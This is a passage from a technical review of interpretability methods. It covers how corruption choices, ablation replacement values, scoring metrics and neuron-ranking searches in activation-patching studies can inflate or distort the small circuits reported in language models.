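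They began with factual recall in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), using 145 pairs of prompts. They patched the MLP blocks in groups of five neighbouring layers, at the last token of the subject. Under noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. Researchers had taken this peak as a sign that middle layers look up the fact. Under token replacement, the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement, depending on how many layers were patched together.

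In the indirect-object task, the two methods detected different sets of heads. With probability as the score, token replacement found one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads, and neither of the two heads that detect a duplicated name. Noise found none of the name movers, two of the S-inhibition heads, and one of the duplicate detectors. All of these heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, so the detections were not spurious, but both lists were far from complete.

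Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise was disrupting the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names. Noise split the attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then gave a recovery of 1.04 under token replacement but only 0.49 under noise. Noise also made one early head seem harmful, although earlier work had found that this head helps with the task. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it fits their explanation that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training.

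The contrast was smaller in a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Measured by logit difference, noise and token replacement each detected five helpful heads, three of which were the same, although Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly disjoint. Noise also detected three apparently harmful heads that token replacement did not.

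Noise does not always exaggerate localisation. Zhang and Nanda patched single MLP blocks in GPT-J while the model solved arithmetic problems. For addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers with random ones gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

A gap between the methods has two possible causes, and the height of a peak can't distinguish them. One is damage of the kind seen in the name movers. The other is that replacing one landmark with another preserves whatever the model does for landmarks in general, so those components can't score, whereas noise may disrupt them and let them score. In that case, the taller peak in GPT-2 XL could include real components that token replacement cancelled out. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the noise results are illusory, but they recommend token replacement wherever a suitable word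 is available.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, repeated the comparison in a much larger model, with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. On 30 prompts, they corrupted that phrase with either noise or ordinary English words. Patching late layers gave similar recoveries under both methods, but patching early layers gave much lower recoveries under noise. Their explanation is that the attention heads that assemble the phrase were receiving incoherent inputs, so they couldn't finish assembling it even after the patch.

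The two corruptions also produced different baselines. The median score, French minus English, was about −0.9 under noise and −2.4 with English words, compared with 5.5 on the clean prompts. A patch that raised the score by 3.2 would therefore count as 50% recovery under noise but about 41% with English words. Kulumba and colleagues concluded that the choice of corruption affected the early-layer percentages but not the overall structure of their circuit.

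### Comparisons among neurons and features

These comparisons concern layers, blocks and attention heads. The closest counterpart at the level of neurons is *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), which studied ESM-3, a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer that predicts hidden amino acids in proteins. When a segment occurs twice in a protein, the model can fill a gap in one copy by using the other. The corrupted inputs damage that other copy.

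Pomerants and colleagues compared four ways of corrupting the segment: replacing every amino acid with its most similar alternative, replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones, shuffling the segment, and masking it entirely. The most similar replacements gave the smallest circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, and the circuits from the other methods largely contained them. This is expected when scores depend on the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, since a chemically similar amino acid should leave more of the model's activations unchanged. However, the smaller circuits also kept most of their faithfulness under the other corruptions, so the extra components seem to have been mostly unnecessary. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of corruption affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed.

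For approximate repeats, they searched for neurons using both similar replacements and shuffling. Shuffling also found 83% of the neurons found with similar replacements, and 73.5% of those that matched a biological concept, such as a group of related amino acids. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise. Even with one type of corruption, only 3,394 of the 9,461 neurons found in any of five runs of the search were found in at least four.

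This is encouraging for premise 2, but all of these corruptions remove the same signal, the match between the two copies. In the two-neuron model, this is like flipping s in several ways while g stays fixed. The result therefore supports the claim that *how* an experimenter removes a signal matters little here, but it doesn't show what would happen if the corruption removed a different signal. The sets of neurons are also not tiny, since preserving most of the circuit's performance took about 3% of the neurons in each layer.

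*CircuitSteer* (2026) varied the contrast more widely in Gemma-2 2B, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. The experimenters kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the comparison prompts. In one task, switching to unrelated web text left almost none of the original connections between features (an overlap of 0.07, where 1 means identical sets). Yet the steering directions the method extracted remained fairly similar, as did their effect on the model's behaviour.

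In a second task, on sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts), unrelated text made the method fail completely. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions and the unrelated text was not, so the comparison could not separate features specific to sycophancy from features for the question format. Avoiding contrasts this broad is a good reason to use minimal pairs.

### What a minimal pair is for

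Heimersheim and Nanda defend the subtraction as the purpose of the method. Any prompt triggers a lot of computation unrelated to the question being studied. To find out how a model gets from the Colosseum to Rome, a researcher needs to hold constant the computation that detects that the text is English, that it states a fact, and that a place name should follow. A well-chosen corrupted prompt does this without the researcher having to understand that computation first. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, comparing a sentence about Angela Merkel with one about Joe Biden will find components that treat the two people differently but, as intended, not components that recognise political leaders in general.

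This defence is sound as long as the conclusion states the contrast. A patching experiment can support the claim that these neurons carry what distinguishes "The parents" from "The parent". Calling them "the agreement circuit" leaves out that comparison, and readers will reasonably take it to mean more than the experiment tested.

In the two-neuron model, calling s "the circuit" after flipping the answer would be wrong for three reasons. An active s doesn't produce the right verb if g is 0, the behaviour doesn't survive the removal of everything except s, and the mechanism has two neurons rather than one. The neuron count is especially easy to misuse, because bringing the two inputs closer together can shorten the list without making the model's computation any simpler.

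The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large can score because Miller and Neo's two prompts call for different articles. Whatever makes the model expect an article after "picked" is likely to be much the same in both runs, so the experiment could not have detected it.

Subtraction probably doesn't explain all the sparsity in the literature, since Arora and colleagues also found comparatively small circuits of neurons without using corrupted inputs. But their result doesn't show how many neurons a given minimal pair leaves out.

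### Several corruptions of one prompt

A researcher can test how much a result depends on the contrast by keeping the clean prompt and changing the corruption. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest this for their imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, where denoising with random words found the final neuron but missed the attention head that copies "Nobel" forward. They propose two more sets of corrupted prompts, one replacing only "Nobel" and one replacing only "Peace".

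If only "Nobel" changes, patching the head restores the answer, because "Peace" is still there for the neuron to combine with the head's output. If only "Peace" changes, the head's output is the same in both runs, so the head scores zero. Patching the neuron fully restores the answer in both cases. The head therefore depends on "Nobel" and the neuron depends on both words, which the original experiment could not show.

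They generally advise using narrow contrasts for exploring and wide ones for confirming. A narrow contrast makes it easier for a single component to score under denoising and helps identify what that component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, a researcher should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, patch the corrupted activations into every component outside it, and check that the behaviour persists.

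The two-neuron model shows how testing a wider corruption can expose a missing contrast. The set containing only s has a recovery of 1 when the corruption flips the answer but 0 when it removes both signals, while {g, s} has a recovery of 1 under every corruption in the table. If a candidate set in a real model has a recovery that falls sharply under a wider corruption, the set probably depends on components that the original pair held constant. If its recovery stays high, the claim about the circuit can cover more than one comparison. *CircuitKIT* also uses corruptions that preserve the answer, such as paraphrases, to test whether a circuit's causal effect survives superficial changes.

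The score also has to suit the corruption. Removing the cue for a verb will expose a neuron that raises "is" and "are" equally only if the researcher also measures how likely the model is to produce a verb. Some neurons, like the twelve that Yavuz found, have nearly the same activation on every prompt that fits the task. To detect their contribution, the researcher has to give them a value from outside the task.

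## How replacement values create or hide an effect

Premise 3 is that the result does not depend on the replacement values. Every ablation experiment needs these values, and a faithfulness test needs many. To test 12 neurons in a model with 80,000, the experimenter has to replace the values of the other 79,988, so the score depends on those replacements as well as on the 12 neurons. A poor choice of values can make unimportant neurons look essential, or a tiny set look sufficient when it isn't.

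### What each value removes

The common choices differ in how much of a neuron's activation they take away.

| Replacement value | What it removes | What it leaves in or adds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The neuron's whole contribution | Nothing from the neuron, but possibly a value it never normally takes | Does the model need this neuron to add anything? |
| Mean over a dataset | Differences between inputs in the dataset | The average, with whatever those inputs share | Does it matter that the neuron varies across these inputs? |
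| Value from another input | What is particular to this input | What the two inputs share, plus information about the other one | Does the output change if the neuron responds to a different input? |
| Optimised constant | Any response to the input | The fixed value that does least harm on the task | How well could the model do if the neuron couldn't respond to the input? |

An MLP neuron at zero adds nothing to the residual stream, though zero isn't always a normal value for it. In the sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, almost every neuron is at zero at any given token. But if a neuron stays near 2.5 on every input, setting it to zero puts later layers into a state that never arose in training.

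Mean ablation and resampling preserve whatever the inputs have in common, such as a "verb next" signal when every sentence needs a verb. That makes them suitable for studying only the choice between "is" and "are". Similarly, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) recommends zero ablation for the indirect-object task if the circuit should include the decision to produce a name, and mean ablation if it should cover only the choice of name.

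### One circuit with many scores

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had measured its faithfulness at 87%, using mean ablation of whole components at token positions that the circuit specifies.

Each change to this procedure affected the score. Resampled values gave lower scores than means, but the difference was statistically significant only when the experimenters ablated whole components rather than the connections between them. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised it substantially, and with the specified token positions the median was well over 100%. This is awkward because Miller and colleagues consider that version the closest match to the original hypothesis.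 Some other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

Even the term "mean ablation" leaves out details that affect the score. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. It was also higher when the experimenters computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages than when they averaged the logit differences first. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can include many prompts on which the circuit behaves unlike the model.

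Some of this variation is reasonable, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so that the algorithm is known in advance. One program reports, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". The model uses one connection, from the input to an attention head, only for the position of each token. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, but resampling leaves it intact because token positions are the same in every input. The connection is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

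Earlier researchers tested search algorithms that used resampling against the zero-ablation circuit, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the three algorithms to work on connections, then compared all three with the resampling circuit instead. All three recovered it perfectly in this model and did the same in a second compiled model.

However, that explanation doesn't cover scores that depend on the number of prompts averaged. Using 100 prompts instead of 50 doesn't change the question, so such a score is less reliable than it looks.

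### Damage from the new value

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue that replacing an activation can harm a model in two ways, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers use. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or receive contradictory signals that put it in a state it never encountered in training. They think only the harm from deletion measures how important a component is.

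They therefore look for the constant that does the least damage. Write M(x) for the full model's output on input x, and M(x; a) for its output when the component is fixed at a. The optimal value is

a* = the a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)) over the task's inputs,

where L measures how far apart the two outputs are. In practice, they start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

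No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than a* on this measure. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can at best equal a*. Resampling from an independently chosen input amounts to drawing a constant at random, so its average damage can't be lower than that of a* either. Any extra damage under these methods must come from spoofing, because a* deletes just as much information about the input.

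Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as a resampled value and 33% as much as the mean. On this account, at least two thirds of the harm from mean-ablating a typical component came from the replacement value.

Values from a corrupted prompt did much better, and the optimal constant caused 89% as much damage as they did. A well-matched corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the clean one, so its activations rarely conflict with the rest of the network. But because of this overlap, they can also carry over information about the clean prompt, so Li and Janson call the method only a partial ablation.

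The replacement value also affects how small a circuit can be. With 1,000 connections intact and everything else at its optimal constant, the best circuit for the task had a loss 88% lower than the best one under resampling, 62% lower than under mean ablation, and 32% lower than with corrupted prompts. For the same model, task and faithfulness threshold, a researcher will therefore report a smaller circuit with optimal constants than with the other values.

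Li and Janson take this as evidence that small circuits explain more than people had thought. They also cite the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade one. Under the other methods, even circuits with fewer connections had losses 84–85% lower. This suggests that the other methods made the handmade circuit look worse than it is, but only if that circuit is roughly right.

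A sceptic could object that the experimenter has tuned the rest of the network to support the circuit. The constants can't carry information about an individual prompt, but they can supply anything that is fixed across the dataset. If every sentence in an agreement task had a plural subject, the optimal constant for an ablated neuron could signal "plural", so the method needs a dataset in which the right answer varies.

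*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, has since adopted a version of the technique that takes less compute. It trains one constant for each component separately, for up to 1,000 steps, and reuses those constants throughout the search for a circuit. Li and Janson instead adjust the constants together with the circuit. Because *MIB* trains each constant while the rest of the model is running normally, that constant may not be the best one when most of the model is ablated, so the guarantee of least damage doesn't carry over to whole circuits.

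A comparison on units closer to neurons supports the distinction between deletion and spoofing. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated randomly chosen entries of the attention heads' outputs before the final projection. With half of these entries ablated in the language model OPT 1.3B, next-token accuracy fell from 55% to about 42% under both zero and mean ablation. It fell to between 26% and 30% when the replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Each method replaced the same entries, so the additional loss came from the replacement values. Using each entry's most common value did slightly better than using the mean, at about 45%.

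The near tie between zero and mean replacement probably depends on which units are replaced. Pochinkov and colleagues found that most attention entries are centred on zero, and they avoided MLP neurons because the activation function in those neurons favours positive values. For an MLP neuron whose average is far from zero, the two methods can give very different results.

### Twelve neurons with nearly constant activations

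The clearest example is the group of twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose values barely vary between capital-city questions. Yavuz gave the model ten of these questions, each with two lettered options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", after three worked examples. The score was the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one.

Yavuz zeroed every neuron in layers 14 and 21, one at a time. He then formed a group of 12 neurons from the six with the largest measured effects and the next six ranked by a gradient-based estimate. For each question, he measured all 4,096 subsets of this group.

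Under zero ablation, the group passed every standard check. Removing all twelve neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while removing twelve random neurons from the same layers had no measurable effect. The effect of removing a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects (R² = 0.99, slope 1.00), and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably. Rephrasing the questions hardly changed the ranking of the subsets (correlations between 0.96 and 1.00). On ten new questions, removing the same group lowered the margin by 24%. Neuron 692 in layer 14 was the strongest for all twenty questions.

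Yavuz then replaced the twelve neurons' activations with their values from other capital-city questions. The median change in the margin was 0% when the other question had the same correct letter, and the margin rose by about 1% when it had the other letter. Using the neurons' average values over other questions also left the margin unchanged. The activations typically had a size of 2.53 and differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing the neurons therefore removed a large, nearly constant signal, while the other replacements left it in place.

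The selection method helps explain how such neurons reached the top of the list. The gradient-based estimate for zero ablation multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the score, so a neuron with a large activation on every question can rank highly even if its activation doesn't distinguish one question from another.

The other checks could not have exposed this, because a group of neurons can pass all of them without carrying any information about Paris. Most random neurons have little effect whatever value they receive, so a random control shows only that the chosen neurons are unusual. A signal that is the same for every question should transfer to new questions. The neurons' effects should also add up if each neuron contributes a fixed amount to later layers that respond almost linearly to it.

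The signal may still do something useful. It's unlikely to be a simple push towards "A", because neuron 692 remained the strongest for every question when the two options were swapped. It could help the model follow the two-option format, like neuron g in the earlier illustration, which signals that the task applies. Or the model may work badly with the neurons set to zero only because it has always run with them near their usual values.

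On Li and Janson's account, nearly all of the 27% would be due to spoofing, since a constant that carries no information about the question repairs the damage. Miller and colleagues would first ask whether following the format is part of the task. On either view, the experiment does not support the claim that these neurons retrieve capitals.

Yavuz limits his conclusion to the questions he tested. All the alternative values came from other capital-city questions, so the neurons might carry something that these questions share. The study also used only one random group per question and tested neurons in only two layers. He recommends a second control that gives the same neurons values from other inputs, to detect content specific to the question. This control did show an effect in his second study, where values from other inputs disrupted the model's answers to two-step questions.

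### Averages that contain the answer

A replacement value can also hide an effect by supplying the information that the experimenter meant to remove. Yavuz's first pilot had this flaw in a mild form, because the average included the question under test. He replaced that average with one computed from a separate set of prompts.

In the earlier example, a neuron had an activation of 1.7 on "The parents" and 0.2 on "The parent". Its average over equal numbers of plural and singular sentences is 0.95, and replacing its activation with that value favours neither answer. Its average over plural sentences alone is about 1.7, so a neuron ablated with that value still signals a plural. If an experimenter used plural-only averages to replace every neuron outside a candidate set, the model could go on producing "are" with almost any candidate set, including an empty one.

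*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) reports an extreme case of such leakage in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system that estimates the direction of motion in a short film. Flyvis is a recurrent network, not a transformer, and its wiring follows anatomical maps of the fly's brain. The experiment tested 604 classes of connection between cell types, rather than neurons, but it had the same form as a faithfulness test. Dhawan kept a few classes intact, replaced the signals in all the others, and checked whether the model still gave the same output on at least six of eight clips.

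No set of up to 60 connections passed in any of the ten models tested when the replacement value was zero. When the replacement was instead each connection's average signal over time on the same clip, a search found passing sets in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of 4.5 connections. This average removes moment-to-moment changes but still differs between clips, so it indicates which clip is playing.

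Only three of the 16 passing sets contained a path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. In the other 13, information from the film could not have reached the output through the intact connections, so the model must have been getting the direction from the replacement signals. Dhawan reports this test only for zero and the leaking average, so part of the gap between the two could come from the harshness of zero ablation, but that can't explain how a set with no path from input to output passed.

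The same leak did much less harm when Dhawan replaced one connection at a time. The leaking averages and averages from separate films, whose patterns moved in other directions, agreed on about 16 of the 20 most important connections. One leaking connection supplies a little information while the rest of the network runs normally, but 600 of them can supply the whole answer. Leakage is therefore a bigger problem in a faithfulness test, which replaces nearly everything, than in a test of single neurons.

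Looking for a missing path is less useful in a transformer, because the residual stream connects the input to the output whichever neurons are ablated. A better check is to ablate everything under study and measure the remaining score. The faithfulness formula that Arora and colleagues use subtracts this score, so a leaked answer doesn't count toward the candidate set's faithfulness. Dividing by the full model's performance without this subtraction leaves the leak in the score.

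Replacement values also affect the gradient-based rankings that many searches start from, because each estimate scales with the gap between an activation and its replacement. Dhawan measured the effect of replacing each connection with its average from separate films, then compared the results with two sets of estimates. Estimates designed for zero ablation had an average rank correlation of 0.13 with the true effects, compared with 0.87 for estimates designed for the average replacement. Both sets generally placed the most important connections near the top, but even the second set included only about 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20.

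### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

Ablation is meant to switch off part of a model, but a patch can activate something that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies this problem in patches of learned directions. Such a patch changes only the component of the activations along one direction, which may mix thousands of neurons, rather than overwriting chosen neurons.

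Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x again:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first hidden neuron varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so it is disconnected. The second has a large output weight, but its activation is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the number to the output.

Suppose the network runs on x = 1 and the researcher patches from a run on x = 5. Patching h₃ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Suppose the researcher instead patches along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. The patch splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

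The second patch is as successful as the first if we look only at the output. But it works by moving h₂ to 2, a value h₂ never takes without patching, based on a difference that the network doesn't normally use.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired output. They patched one learned direction in the MLP block of layer 8, to which Wang and colleagues had given no significant role. This removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the two names, whereas patching the whole block increased it slightly, by 8%.

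That block has 3,072 neurons and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space can't affect anything downstream. Removing the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Removing an irrelevant part shouldn't weaken a patch that copies what the model uses. In the same test, the effect of a learned direction in the residual stream fell much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

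Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. In the original paper, Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the number, and two other directions become the disconnected and dormant pair. They argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream.

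They also consider another description of the same facts, in which the block contains two real signals that normally cancel and the patch changes only one of them. They find this unlikely because their results suggest that every MLP block between two communicating components would need such a pair. The disagreement is therefore partly about what should count as the model's own pathway, which can't be determined from the output after a patch.

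Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, avoid the question of labels by asking how patching one part of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole state. They prove that if a researcher splits a state into perpendicular parts and patches each one separately, the effects add up to the effect of patching the whole state, as long as the changes are small enough for the model to respond almost linearly. In that case, one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

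The simplest case has two coordinates. The input changes only the first, by 1, and the output depends only on the second. Patching the whole state doesn't change the output, but patching only the direction halfway between the two coordinates changes it by 1/2, and patching only the perpendicular direction changes it by −1/2. Makelov and colleagues described an illusion of this form.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the excess to how researchers train the direction. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the patch has matched the effect of replacing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a film-review sentiment task, a direction trained this way moved the output three times as far as patching the entire final state, which already has the same effect as replacing the input. Training the direction to match that effect instead brought the result close to it across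 fourteen models. A learned direction that has a larger effect than patching the whole state is therefore not better evidence that someone has isolated the mechanism.

### From directions to whole neurons

Whole-neuron patching avoids part of this problem. In the toy network, patching both h₁ and h₂ as neurons gives (5, 0, 1), and the output remains 1. The dormant neuron stays inactive because its value in the other run is also 0. If each patched value comes from a real run, every patched neuron receives a value it can take, which patching along a learned direction doesn't guarantee.

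Patching can still create a combination of values that no input produces. For example, two neurons might both have an activation of 0 on the corrupted input and 3 on the clean one, with output vectors u and −u. Their contributions cancel in both runs. Patching only the first neuron sets the activations to 3 and 0, which never occur together, and adds 3u to the stream. If u raises the right answer's logit, this neuron can have a high recovery even though the pair makes no difference to the model's ordinary behaviour.

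Comparing the chosen neurons with their whole block can reveal such a case, because patching the block restores both members of the pair. If the neurons recover far more than the block, part of their score comes from leaving out neurons that counteract them. The "an" neuron that Miller and Neo found in GPT-2 Large passes this check, since it recovers 50% and its block recovers 49%. The learned direction in GPT-2 small recovers 46.7%, but its block recovers −8%, so it fails.

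Even the larger patch is an imperfect reference. In Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the entire residual stream at two words of a film review, the adjective and the verb. At layers 14 and 15, this moved the output about 20% further than replacing the whole input did. The patched values all came from one real run, but the states at the other words came from a different one.

Ablation can also set neurons to values, or combinations of values, that no input produces. If a neuron is at 1.7 on half the inputs and 0.2 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 0.95, a value it may never take. Resampling each neuron from a different input gives values that each occur on some input but may never occur together. Taking all the values from the same input makes them consistent with one another, but they can still conflict with the neurons left intact.

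## How the score and the search can produce a short list

Premise 4 is that the set is smaller than the score and search alone would produce. Testing this requires comparing the set with the one that the same score and search would return from a network in which thousands of neurons each contribute a little.

### Large percentages from small gaps

A small gap between the clean and corrupted scores can inflate recovery. Suppose the logit difference is 0.4 on the clean input and 0.2 on the corrupted one, and a patch raises it from 0.2 to 0.35. The patch has moved the logit difference by only 0.15, but the recovery is 0.15/0.2, or 75%. On a pair with a gap of 6, the same change would give a recovery of 2.5%.

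Averaging recovery percentages over prompts can hide how small the gap between the two answers was on some of them. Suppose a patch restores 1.5 of a 6-point gap on one pair (25%) and 0.15 of a 0.2-point gap on another (75%). The average of the two percentages is 50%, but the total restored divided by the total gap is 1.65/6.2, or 27%. Averaging the percentages counts every pair equally, including pairs on which the model barely distinguishes the two answers, while dividing the totals weights each pair by its gap.

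*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* recommends dividing the totals. Its experiments included a separate search for each prompt of one agreement template in GPT-2 small, with a target of 826 connections per circuit. Most of these circuits had a faithfulness close to 1, but one was off by about 20. The extreme values usually came from prompts with almost no gap between the clean and corrupted scores. Without the division, the mismatch between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Another cause was that the less important connections made up more of the total effect on prompts with a small gap, so a circuit of fixed size captured less of it.

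On the prompt with the worst score, a circuit of 31 connections came within 0.27 of a perfect score, while some larger circuits missed by around 80. A search that stopped at the first good score would have returned that small circuit. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, uses a similar stopping rule. Its search starts with the 100 highest-ranked connections and adds 20 at a time until the average recovery is between 99% and 101%. An average over many prompts is steadier than a single score, but it can still be 100% when half the prompts are at 0% and the other half at 200%.

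*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a safeguard for ratios. Before computing a ratio, the researchers resample their data to get an interval for the denominator. They report the ratio only if that interval excludes zero, and they print the denominator next to it. A patching study could do the same with the gap between the clean and corrupted scores.

### Steps that look larger in probability

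Some studies measure recovery in probabilities instead of logits, which changes how much credit each neuron gets. If only two tokens are possible, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the logit difference. Suppose m is −4 on the corrupted input and 4 on the clean one, and four neurons each add 2 to m.

| Change in m | Share of the logit gap | Share of the probability gap |
|---|---|---|
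| −4 to −2 | 25% | 10.5% |
| −2 to 0 | 25% | 39.5% |
| 0 to 2 | 25% | 39.5% |
| 2 to 4 | 25% | 10.5% |

The four neurons do identical work, but in a search that adds them one at a time, the second would score almost four times as much as the first. Patched separately, each recovers 10.5%, for a total of 42%, while patching all four together recovers 100%. A researcher could mistake this for cooperation between the neurons, but it comes entirely from the curve that converts logits to probabilities. Scoring in probabilities also tends to make neurons that work against the behaviour harder to detect. A harmful neuron that lowers m from −4 to −6 causes a drop of 25% of the logit gap but only 1.6% of the probability gap.

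Probabilities are useful when a task has several right answers, such as completing a date with any later year, because the probabilities of separate tokens, unlike their logits, can be added up. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that the logit difference extends poorly to such tasks.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that a circuit's logit difference can be larger than the full model's. A search that maximises logit difference may therefore select a set that overshoots the model over one that matches it. KL divergence avoids this problem because it penalises any departure from the model's probabilities.

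Even KL divergence can select the worse of two circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size on four tasks in pretrained language models. They scored faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then used 100 new prompts to measure how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. Across four search methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the model less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

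When Geng and colleagues made circuits by randomly editing published ones instead of searching for them, the rate on the same tasks was 4.4% to 7.8%, and the average loss in agreement was between 1 and 4 percentage points. The rate may have been higher among searched circuits because each search had already favoured circuits that happen to suit the score, or because those circuits were harder to tell apart. Some reversals are expected, because a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer while a larger change leaves a confident one the same. Both measures used resampled replacement values, so neither tested the circuits in an undisturbed model.

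### Ten neurons out of 3,072

Sorting neurons by their effect can make a few of them look like a mechanism even when the score is sound. Suppose an invented MLP block has 3,072 neurons, the same number as one block of GPT-2 small. Each neuron's effect on the score, measured as a share of the total gap, is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The effects add up, and they are not concentrated in any small group of neurons.

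The sum of 3,072 such draws has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √3,072, or about 1.1. A total of 1, meaning that patching the whole block recovers the whole gap, is therefore an ordinary outcome. If the total is 1, patching the neurons in order from most helpful to most harmful gives roughly these results:

| Number of neurons patched | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.5 |
| About 1,540 (all the helpful ones) | 25 |
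| 3,072 | 1 |

A researcher who stopped at ten neurons would report that 0.3% of the block recovers 60% of the behaviour, and one who stopped at 18 would report full recovery. Those 18 would also pass the standard ablation tests in this additive block. Ablating the other 3,054 neurons leaves the full score, and ablating only the 18 leaves a score near zero, because the effects of the other 3,054 cancel out. Comparing the 18 with the whole block doesn't expose the problem either, since both have a recovery score of 1.

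The negative effects reveal the problem with the short list. The effects of the ten most harmful neurons sum to about −0.6, so the block also contains an equally strong "circuit" against the behaviour. The absolute effects of all the neurons in the block sum to about 49, and the ten best neurons account for only 1.2% of that.

If a few neurons produced the effect and the rest contributed almost nothing, the curve of recovery against set size would rise to about 1 and stay there. In this block, it climbs to 25 before falling back. A researcher who tested only small sets would miss this.

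Testing on held-out prompts helps only if the effects vary between prompts. If the 3,072 measured effects reflect chance features of the prompts used in the search, the top ten neurons will have almost no effect on new prompts. If half of the variance is stable across prompts, they will recover about 30%. If the effects are fixed properties of the network, they will still recover 60%. A result can therefore replicate fully on new prompts even when the short list comes from ranking neurons in a diffuse mechanism.

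Real networks needn't resemble this one, and some published results are clearly more concentrated. The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large recovered 50% by itself. For the largest of 5,120 normal draws to reach that level, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.14, seven times the value used here. The illustration gives more reason to doubt claims about sets of ten or twenty neurons, each with a modest effect.

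An exploratory experiment on Gemma-2 2B used attribution patching to rank neurons by their estimated effect on one logit. Patching the top 100 raised that logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. In a public reply, a commenter argued that this should be unsurprising, because even random neurons would include a small set with a large effect, and sorting by gradient would find it.

The commenter was right about the ratio. In the invented block, the top 100 neurons recover 4.5 and a random 100 recover about 0.03 on average, so the ratio is over 100 even with no concentration. The ratio of 221 is also unstable because its denominator is close to zero. The experimenter answered that the ranking used the activation difference as well as the gradient, and that the chosen neurons had sharper peaks of activation than average (7.95 standard deviations against 4.13). That is some evidence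 of structure, but multiplying by the activation difference favours neurons whose activations vary widely, so the ranking may also partly explain the sharp peaks.

The experimenter also reversed the activation changes, and the effect weakened or reversed, as a real causal effect should. But the invented block would also pass this test, because reversing the changes in its best ten neurons turns 0.6 into −0.6.

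### Neurons that gradient rankings miss

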